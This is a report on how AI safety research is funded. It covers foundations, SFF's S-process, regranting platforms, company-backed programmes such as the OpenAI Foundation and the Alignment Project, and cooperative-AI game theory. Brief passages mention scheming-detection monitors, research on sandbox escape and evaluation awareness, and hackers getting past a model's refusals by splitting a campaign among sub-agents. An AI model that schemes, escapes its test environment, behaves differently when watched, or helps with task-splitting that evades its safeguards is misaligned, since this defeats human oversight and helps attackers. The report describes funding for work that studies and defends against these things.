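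The base grant also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and shared infrastructure for the field. Coefficient has therefore delegated a small part of its grantmaking to Resolution. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show some success.

The grant departs from the 2025 call, which favoured experiments and set a high bar for new approaches to superintelligence. Resolution's argument that AI systems can now help with theory may explain part of the change. Coefficient also says it wants to "bet big from the start" on teams it has great confidence in.

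On 9 September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find more founders. It has published a list of organisations it would like to exist, and it especially hopes to attract people working at frontier developers. Applicants can ask for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to start an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand it. There is no deadline. Coefficient automatically discards submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, or that look as if an AI system wrote them.

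Project Tailwind could fill gaps that no applicant has noticed. It also makes the field more dependent on Coefficient's opinion of what is missing, because founders who use it pick a project from Coefficient's list, while ordinary applicants may bring ideas the foundation hasn't had.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes Jaan Tallinn's money very differently. It recruits about a dozen evaluators, called recommenders, and combines their opinions using the S-process (short for "simulation process"). The steps below come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its guidance for 2026.

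An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally has to win one of its quick grants, called a Speculation Grant, before recommenders will evaluate the application. The application form requests this grant automatically. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one.

Each recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be once the applicant has received a given amount. The recommenders discuss and adjust their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he would value letting each of them direct the next dollar. Software turns these curves into a list of grants, and Tallinn can make some final changes.

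The curves contain more information than a ranking. A recommender may think that the best applicant urgently needs $200,000 but would have little use for another $200,000. The curve shows where the value of more money drops, so the software can then fund someone else, whereas a ranking would only put that applicant first.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 to give away in slices of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering a research lab, a policy group and a training course. The invented numbers below show how much each recommender values giving each applicant a first, second and third slice.

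| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 7, 4 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Policy group | 6, 3, 0 | 9, 8, 5 |
| Training course | 5, 2, 0 | 6, 1, 0 |

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the allocation as taking turns, with each person giving to the best opportunity still available. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who has taken part in SFF's process four times.

Suppose the donor trusts Ana and Ben equally and Ana goes first. She gives the lab a slice she values at 10, and Ben gives the policy group one he values at 9. Ana then gives the lab a second slice (7), and Ben gives the policy group a second (8). Ana would value a third slice for the lab at only 4, so she uses her last turn to fund the course (5). Ben valued the course's first slice at 6, but Ana has already funded it and he values a second at only 1, so he gives the policy group a third slice (5). The lab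 ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $300,000 and the course with $100,000.

If the donor trusted Ana more, he could give the last turn to her instead of Ben. She would give the lab a third slice (4), bringing the totals to $300,000 for the lab and $200,000 for the policy group.

Ana could also get this result by lying. If she claimed to value the course's first slice at only 3, the software would spend her third turn on the lab, and Ben would pay for the course. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. It helps that the recommenders discuss their curves with one another.

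SFF also adds a simulated recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone else's. This helps applicants that many recommenders like fairly well. In 2025, $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research non-profit, came from the simulated recommender. The S-process also lets a few enthusiasts fund an applicant without persuading the rest. Three recommenders on one panel supplied $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million, and the simulated recommender supplied nothing. A committee that voted on each grant might well have rejected MIRI.

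Other donors can use the same curves to decide what to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates which groups would have gained from a larger budget. With another $5 million, the biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 and METR $220,000. With another $15 million, SecureBio would have received only $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. This suggests that the recommenders saw an urgent but limited need at SecureBio, and room for much more spending at METR.

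SFF also offers some of its money as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 total. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such terms, because their grants would bring in outside money.

The algorithm can combine hurried judgements consistently, but it can't make them better informed, and it can make them look more precise than they are. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, calls the process "highly time constrained". He reports that he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb.

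### The 2026 round

SFF expected its main 2026 round to give away $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended 115 grants totalling $63.13 million. Twelve recommenders worked on three panels: one general, one on freedom and one on fairness.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom panel | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness panel | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
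| Average of all recommenders | none | $10.40M |

The Freedom panel is meant to look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, but its members can recommend any application. In 2025 they directed $13.99 million, although applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all the panels together. A panel's total therefore depends largely on how much Tallinn and his fellow funder trust its members, and is a poor guide to how much the two funders care about freedom or fairness. The 2025 money was also spread across far fewer subjects than the panels' names suggest, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biology, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

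In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in SFF's first round with more than one funder. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million of the total, almost the same as the $34.33 million SFF recommended he give in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone was above the top of the estimated range, so Moskovitz's arrival doesn't fully explain why the estimate was wrong. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men are heavily exposed to AI, so their fortunes may rise and fall together.

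The organisers have acknowledged that the round went badly in several ways. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the process, wrote in September that it had "created confusion and uncertainty". Some evaluators objected strongly, decisions came late, and the company did not go ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. The company has also said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

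During the round, SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. SFF's early messages wrongly implied that the panel could approve or veto grants, but its role was only advisory. SFF has named four of the nine organisations. Three of them (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received funding recommendations from SFF in 2025, so organisations that may seek money from SFF were commenting on other people's grants.

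*SFF is very suboptimal*, a broader criticism by one of the 2026 recommenders, describes the process as slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender thought the decisions were "moderately good" and guessed that they produced more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. This is only one participant's guess, but losing even a quarter of that potential value would be equivalent to wasting about $16 million of the 2026 round.

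### Quick grants and regranting

A student who needs $5,000 for a summer project can't wait six to eight months for an SFF round, and it wouldn't make sense for Coefficient to spend days investigating such a small request. Other funds handle these grants by asking fewer questions and letting fewer people decide.

| Programme | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
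| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, sometimes longer |

On Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly and anyone can donate to them. Regrantors with their own budgets can also approve grants without consulting a committee. With the equivalent of two full-time staff, the platform had funded about 167 projects with $7.05 million by 1 November 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. BlueDot Impact makes smaller grants. It has made 1,276 of them, worth $9.15 million in total or about $7,200 each, almost all in 2026. In September, Coefficient transferred its programme for people who want to change careers to BlueDot.

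A quick decision by one person leaves more room for favouritism and mistakes. Manifund deals with this partly by publishing everything, so outsiders can see who funded whom. The small sums also limit the damage, since wasting $7,200 costs less than paying several senior people to investigate.

These funds can't support everyone who wants money. Manifund runs a separate project, grantmaking.ai, which gave away $1 million in 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%. Its reviewers endorsed 91, which suggests that many of the applications it didn't fund were not obviously bad.

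The Long-Term Future Fund had filled this role since 2017. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025. It closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction, which had made it hard to fund individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million and one full-time employee. By 1 November it had not published any grants.

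Several of the old fund's managers now plan to make grants part-time through Lightcone Commons, which has adapted the S-process for many donors at once. Donors can join without promising money in advance and choose which evaluators to follow. If two donors want to support the same project, the system splits the cost between them. Applicants answer only four questions. The platform also invites some people to make immediate grants on their own authority and repays them from the next round.

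Lightcone Commons hopes to eventually run a funding round every month. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that passes through them, and the platform charges another 3%. At those rates, fees on the $45 million expected from the first round would come to $2.25 million, although large donors pay less. The 2% fee gives evaluators a reason to do the work, but it also pays them more for moving more money, whether or not their choices turn out well.

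### The shortage of grantmakers

Before the 2025 call, a shortage of technical specialists limited Open Philanthropy's spending. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said the work had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". He added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

By 2026 good projects were no longer scarce, but grantmaking staff still were. Coefficient told job applicants in May that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it failed to fill a post, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

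One SFF recommender was puzzled that Coefficient doesn't fund organisations the way SFF does. SFF hires people for a month or two to give millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The recommender argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

A Coefficient grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money. The organisation might be looking for other donors, or its next project might be useful but below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might also have funded it recently and lack the time to look again. The main reason was that Coefficient's staff spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to start new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

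This reply is reasonable, but it means the shortage is partly a choice. Coefficient could spend more with the same staff if it lowered its standards or made more routine grants to groups it already trusts, but it believes finding new founders will do more good. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see the applications Coefficient turns down or the organisations it decides not to start.

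### Rejections without scores

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, shut down in 2025 after the main funders turned it down. Its director then published a detailed attack on how those funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored each application against written criteria. For example, a housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many flats as it had promised. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see everyone's scores afterwards.

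Open Philanthropy published criteria for grants in AI governance, including an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of its plans, but weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund used numerical ratings. The lead investigator rated an application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own ratings, and the average had to clear a threshold. The fund had no written rules for what earned a particular rating.

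Some grantmakers defended their reliance on judgement. One worried that if advocates earned points for meeting congressional staff, they would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. Another had hoped to compare projects by how much they reduced the chance of catastrophe per dollar, but concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right.

Written scores would make it harder for grantmakers to apply one standard to friends and another to strangers, and applicants could see why they had failed. Scores would be less useful for finding the best projects. The homelessness programmes could count flats and insured clients, which are close to their goals. In AI safety, someone would have to guess how many points a published paper or a meeting in Congress deserves, and would never find out whether the guess was right. A funder could still publish its scores as a record of its reasons, and overrule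 them when it had a good argument.

Better feedback would reach only those who are able to apply. Manifund lists six of its thirteen funders as accepting general applications, and those six account for only about 8% of the money it expects in 2026. Coefficient takes proposals on particular topics, but the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety money. Longview and Macroscopic mostly look for grantees themselves, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most of the proposals it receives.

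### Research or political advocacy?

The director complained more broadly that funders prefer research to politics. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but hardly anyone to turn them into bills and persuade legislators to vote for them. He blamed the backgrounds of the grantmakers, many of whom had been researchers.

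Open Philanthropy gave the director a different explanation. It praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record was too weak. It also told him that money for lobbying groups was scarce because gifts to them are politically sensitive and get less favourable tax treatment. If that is right, a funder could value advocacy highly and still pay for less of it than research. The director had an interest in the dispute, and his ratio came from his own count. But a tax disadvantage doesn't show that the current balance is good, and he was right that a policy paper changes little if no one acts on it.

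Not all funders share this preference. Shapira (2026), one of the 2026 recommenders, told potential applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on training large models and a global off switch. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode. Coefficient has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

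The Future of Life Institute, which ran the first research grants in 2015, has moved much further towards public campaigning. Its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, about the same as its first round, but went to eight organisations rather than 37 projects. The largest grant, $2.3 million, still went to a centre for AI risk management and alignment, while $1 million went to HITRECORD, a media company.

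The Future of Life Institute now uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", a public assembly, a campaign called Protect What's Human and an index that grades AI companies on safety. It has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reconsiders them. Its only open grant programme pays people to make online content about the dangers of AI.

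## Why do AI companies pay for safety research outside their own walls?

Frontier developers have their own safety teams, which can study unreleased models with more computing power than most universities could afford. The companies also give money, computing time and free model access to people they don't employ. Rivals can read whatever those people publish, and some of it may be unflattering to the company that supported the work.

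Most of these programmes are small compared with the foundations' budgets. The exception is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project in February 2026, it argued that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that independent teams could explore ideas outside any one company's plans. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it also wanted to fund research that would still matter if today's methods stopped working, because a breakthrough might change the alignment problem. A company whose business depends on those methods is badly placed to do that research itself.

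Companies also say they want more people in the field and independent tests of their models. Critics suggest more self-interested motives. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argued that both industries used such funding to look socially responsible and to find sympathetic academics. A company might also use grants to try out potential employees, or point to its voluntary programmes when legislators propose compulsory ones.

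One grant can serve several of these purposes. A company that pays a student to study deceptive models may get a useful paper and an early look at someone it would like to hire. The company's public statements won't show which mattered more, but the programme's design and later history give some clues.

| If the company mainly wants | Outsiders should expect to see |
|---|---|
| More safety researchers | Former grantees at universities, institutes and rival companies |
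| Independent checks | Grantees it did not choose, with good access to its models and freedom to publish bad news |
| Answers no firm would buy alone | Joint funds that last for years and publish their results |
| New employees | Many grantees joining the company |
| A better reputation | Big announcements, then slow payment or a quiet closure |
| Fewer laws | New programmes when governments are considering rules, and lobbying against compulsory versions |

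These signs are only suggestive, since a fund may close because its administrator went out of business, and a company that hires its grantees may still have enlarged the field.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

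The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none of what it acquired later. If the company had secured 100 units by then, the team's share would be 20. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, which fits the stated aim of bringing new people into the field.

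Applications closed in February 2024. Three months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received its 20% share of computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen unnamed people, who may have had other grievances. OpenAI could have responded by publishing how much computing power the team had used.

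At least some of the outside money did arrive. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists a $950,000 grant for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, among the gifts that OpenAI's nonprofit made in 2024. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in total that year, so it can't have paid for the whole $10 million programme then.

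Managers can move chips from a safety team to a product team whenever priorities change, but they can't easily take back a grant that a university has already received. Still, the grantees lost the people at OpenAI who were most likely to use their results.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can avoid the free-rider problem by sharing the cost of research. If ten companies each paid $1 million towards a study that saved each of them $3 million, each would end up $2 million better off, though any one of them would gain more if only the others paid. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, applied this idea when they launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023.

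Philanthropists also paid for part of the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Packard and McGovern foundations as supporters, but does not list how much each gave. Public records do show one contribution, $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024.

The companies announced the fund a week before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. They presented it as a way to keep a promise, made at the White House that July, to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. The timing fits the suspicion that they wanted to show governments that voluntary measures were enough, but they could also have sincerely wanted to get something done and used the summit as a deadline.

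The last round of grants, announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 of the more than 100 organisations that sent proposals, an average of at least $450,000 each. Many of the projects measure dangerous abilities. Researchers at Morgan State University are comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and the biosecurity group SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can perform tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, is building monitors meant to detect scheming from an agent's outward behaviour alone. Every developer could use such tools, and outsiders could use them to compare different companies' models. The choice of projects therefore supports the companies' claim that they wanted independent evaluation.

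The Meridian Institute, the non-profit that administered the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This put an industry body in direct charge of grants to people who test its members' products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026.

The Forum valued the fund at more than $10 million at its launch and still used that figure two years later, so the companies had probably added little. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times the fund's stated value to safety, security and field-building. If the companies believed their own argument for joint research, they should have had a reason to contribute more as their models became more capable.

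### Fellowships and free model access

Anthropic launched a fellowship for safety researchers in December 2024. The first cohort worked full-time for six months, with a stipend of $2,100 a week, a separate computing budget and mentors from Anthropic's staff. The fellows were not employees, and the company expected them to make their research public.

Anthropic later reported that about 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full-time, the most direct evidence of recruitment from any programme discussed here. Anthropic had been open that it might hire good fellows. The effect on the field depends on what those fellows would have done otherwise. Hiring someone who would have spent her career writing advertising software adds a researcher to the field, while hiring someone who would have joined a university laboratory takes one away from independent research. The other 60% can take the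 training that Anthropic paid for to any employer.

Anthropic also gives safety researchers free credits for its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to its models. With enough credits, an outsider could run thousands of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, and count how often it deceives the user. The API doesn't expose the model's weights or internal activity. Researchers who need those have to study open models, whose developers publish the weights, and the findings may not apply to Claude. Anthropic can also withdraw the credits, which may discourage researchers from criticising the company.

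OpenAI has used API credits to supplement a small cash budget. In August 2026 it chose 14 outside projects on the economic and social effects of AI from more than 400 proposals, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports. The six-month projects share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in credits. Some concern AI safety, but others are less closely related to it. For example, researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul will use AI to analyse the Korean parliament's records and assess how well it oversees the government.

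This programme grew out of OpenAI's framework for industrial policy, and the company judged applicants partly on whether their policy ideas were feasible. The programme therefore looks more like part of OpenAI's policy work than support for basic safety research, though the research may still be sound.

A smaller gift comes with better protection for the researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to an international network that studies AI's effects on children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A company interested only in good publicity would have had little reason to agree to these terms.

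### Gifts of computing and expertise

Suppliers to the AI industry have started to give as well. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million, about 25 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The market price of computing time includes the supplier's profit, so the gift may cost Nvidia much less than $250 million.

Computing time is almost as useful as cash to a university group that can't get enough chips, but much less useful to one that needs another researcher. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in safety research. It sells chips to most of the leading developers, so it gains when customers and governments trust AI agents enough to use more of them, whichever company makes the agents.

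Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. The fund will pay for researchers' hours, API costs, conference stipends and the time of experts from Mercor's platform. Its topics include sandbox escape, in which an AI system gets out of its test environment, and evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that someone is testing it. Researchers can apply at any time but must be based in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution.

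Small companies can apply to Mercor's fund only if they "do not sell AI training data", according to Manifund. Mercor works in that market, so the rule keeps its money away from competitors. The rule is sensible business and doesn't make the research worse, but it shows that Mercor designed the fund with its commercial interests in mind.

Larger in-kind gifts are harder to value. In September 2026 OpenAI offered $1 billion in subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and support to organisations such as water utilities and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Much of this is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it isn't comparable with a $1 billion grant budget.

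### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls the company its money comes from. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring that gave the charity about 26% of the for-profit business, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. The charity started 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described by Slashdot.

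The charity had little recent experience of giving money away. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its $7.6 million in grants in 2024 included the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and the $950,000 for Berkeley, so at least a quarter went to AI safety. In 2025 it gave five times as much, but almost all went to 208 community nonprofits.

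Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called those community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The grants came to about 0.02% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of the year. That comparison is a little harsh, because those assets were almost entirely a stake in an unlisted company, which the foundation could not simply spend.

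American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it can go more slowly. A slower pace will leave more money for later grants if OpenAI's value keeps rising, but the foundation will have missed its chance to sell at a high price if the value falls. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a charitable "public good" fund, according to The Standard's *Musk says every child in the US will get two SpaceX shares* (2026).

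### The argument for AI resilience

In his essay on the foundation's AI resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Cities kept burning down until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire brigades and building codes. Early electrical systems killed workers and bystanders. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to switch on a light.

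Zaremba concludes that a powerful technology becomes safe when society builds many layers of protection around it. Societies had thousands of years to do this for fire and decades for electricity, but he thinks they have only a few years for AI. OpenAI's early team believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

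The programme starts with four areas. In biology, it favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose. In cybersecurity, it plans to help organisations that can't afford good defences. Its work on model safety is meant to keep AI systems truthful and under human control. For young people, it will begin by paying for independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

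Funding physical defences such as air filters has an advantage over relying on alignment alone. Filters can still remove an engineered virus from the air if all AI safeguards fail, and they work whether or not AI developers cooperate. The filters a grant pays for also protect people from natural outbreaks.

The comparison with fire is weaker on responsibility, because fire has no manufacturer, while a few companies decide how capable the next AI models will be and when to release them. Those companies could reduce the danger at its source by moving more slowly, an option Zaremba doesn't discuss. Building codes also work largely because governments enforce them. A foundation can pay for an independent testing laboratory, but it can't make a developer hand over its models. It is convenient for an AI company to argue that the rest of society should do so much of the work, though that doesn't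 make the argument wrong.

### What the foundation has promised, approved and paid

The $25 billion pledge had no timetable, but in March 2026 the foundation set itself a goal of at least $1 billion within a year. The goal is broader than the pledge because it includes jobs and community programmes. It also counts grant agreements the foundation has approved, whether or not it has paid them.

By that measure, the foundation has moved quickly. According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in late September 2026 that the foundation had approved more than $750 million and paid nearly $200 million. In early December, TMTPost reported that approvals had reached $1 billion, which means the foundation met its goal months early.

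Its 2026 announcements show how it divides the money between causes.

| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April | First life-science grants | $100M |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250M |
| June | AI resilience | More than $130M, not yet final |
| September | Open data for health research | More than $125M |
| October | Community nonprofits | $50M |
| October | Helping cities use AI | $50M, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation |

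These sums are at different stages. The foundation announced the jobs money as a budget, with the first projects due later in the year, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, a Russian report based on Reuters. The foundation planned to run some of those projects itself. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 recipients of the community money. These recipients may spend it as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. The cities programme began with an open call for proposals, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership*.

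The six announcements total about $705 million, 18% of it for AI resilience. If AI resilience money were split equally between its four areas, model safety would get about $33 million. The actual split is unknown because the foundation had not published a list of AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026, almost five months after Zaremba wrote that it was finalising them. AI resilience covers much more than model safety, so Manifund's $250 million estimate for 2026 is probably too high as a measure of research on AI systems themselves.

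Only the life-science and resilience announcements, which total about $355 million, clearly count towards the $25 billion pledge. They make up 1.4% of it, or 2.4% with the jobs programme included. It isn't clear which figure is right, because Zaremba describes the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda but says the foundation is developing that work separately.

The foundation may also be short of people who can judge safety research. Manifund could find only three publicly named members of the resilience team, one of whom leads the work on biology. In July 2026 the foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. Hires like this move staff from one funder to another without adding to the number in the field.

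### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund backed by companies, foundations and a government. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations. Grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get computing time and expert advice.

OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund. The institute selects the projects, and OpenAI said its money would pay for more of those the institute had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

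The British government said in February 2026 that the fund's first round would support about 60 projects in eight countries. The fund's subjects include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much computing different problems require). Researchers in the fields that seem remote from AI safety have long worked on a problem that alignment researchers also face, which is how to check the work of someone who knows more than you do.

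A standard teaching example shows how someone can catch a false claim about something he can't see. A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she will always be right. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

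Alignment researchers would like people to be able to question an AI system in a similar way, but "this plan is safe" lacks the precision and simple test of "these balls are different colours". A company under pressure to release its next model may not want to spend years finding out whether the method works for such claims. This makes the research a good subject for a joint fund, and it matches OpenAI's stated reason for contributing.

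The fund also passes more of the tests for independence than the other company programmes. Because the institute chooses the grantees, contributors can't quietly favour future employees or keep out a likely critic. They can still improve their reputations cheaply, because a company's name appears on the list of backers whether it gave £5 million or £50,000. Being selected also doesn't give researchers the right to study a contributor's unreleased models, so the fund is better suited to developing new ideas than to checking particular companies.

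The institute also has a conflict of interest, since it tests models made by some of the companies that contribute. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate non-profit, administers OpenAI's grant, which puts some distance between the company and the institute. The grant's small size matters more, because the government could replace it for about £6 million, so OpenAI would gain little by threatening to withdraw.

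## Why do funders back research on cooperation between AI systems?

Funders of cooperative AI worry that interactions between many AI systems working for different people may turn out badly for everyone, even if each system is safe on its own.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the owner well, but if thousands of people use such assistants, every restaurant will be fully booked and half empty. A developer who tested only one assistant would not find this problem.

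A group of agents can also do harm that no single agent would agree to. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes hackers who got round a model's safeguards by dividing their campaign among several sub-agents. A model that refuses to break into a company's network may still list the machines on it, or write a login script, if it sees only that part of the job.

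A company can test its own agents, but it can't control the agents they will meet, and most safety tests still examine one model at a time. Funders also have a reason to start early. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that cooperation depends on shared conventions and protocols, which are hard to replace once everyone uses them.

### A trade that both sides want

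Suppose a buyer's AI agent and a seller's AI agent agree on a price of $60 for some data. The data are worth $100 to the buyer and cost the seller $20 to prepare. The agents must act at the same time, they will never meet again, and no court will enforce the deal. The table shows what each owner gains or loses.

| | Seller's agent delivers | Seller's agent withholds the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent pays** | Buyer +$40, seller +$40 | Buyer −$60, seller +$60 |
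| **Buyer's agent keeps the money** | Buyer +$100, seller −$20 | Buyer $0, seller $0 |

The buyer gains by not paying, whatever the seller's agent does. If the data arrive, the buyer is $100 better off instead of $40, and if they don't, the buyer avoids losing $60. The seller likewise gains by withholding the data. Two agents that serve their owners faithfully will therefore both cheat, and each owner will miss out on $40.

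Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent agents would not escape it, since they would only realise sooner that cheating benefits them. Promises don't help either, because each agent would have the same reason to break its promise.

According to Dafoe and colleagues, a conditional commitment solves the problem. Suppose the seller's agent can bind itself to deliver if and only if the buyer pays, and the buyer's agent can verify this. The buyer's agent then has to choose between gaining $40 and gaining nothing, so it pays, and the seller's agent must deliver. An unconditional commitment to deliver would fail because the buyer's agent would keep the money.

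Deposits can also make an honest deal better for each owner than cheating, as long as each agent expects the other to be honest. If each agent leaves $70 with a trusted third party and forfeits it by cheating an honest partner, cheating earns the buyer only $30 and costs the seller $10.

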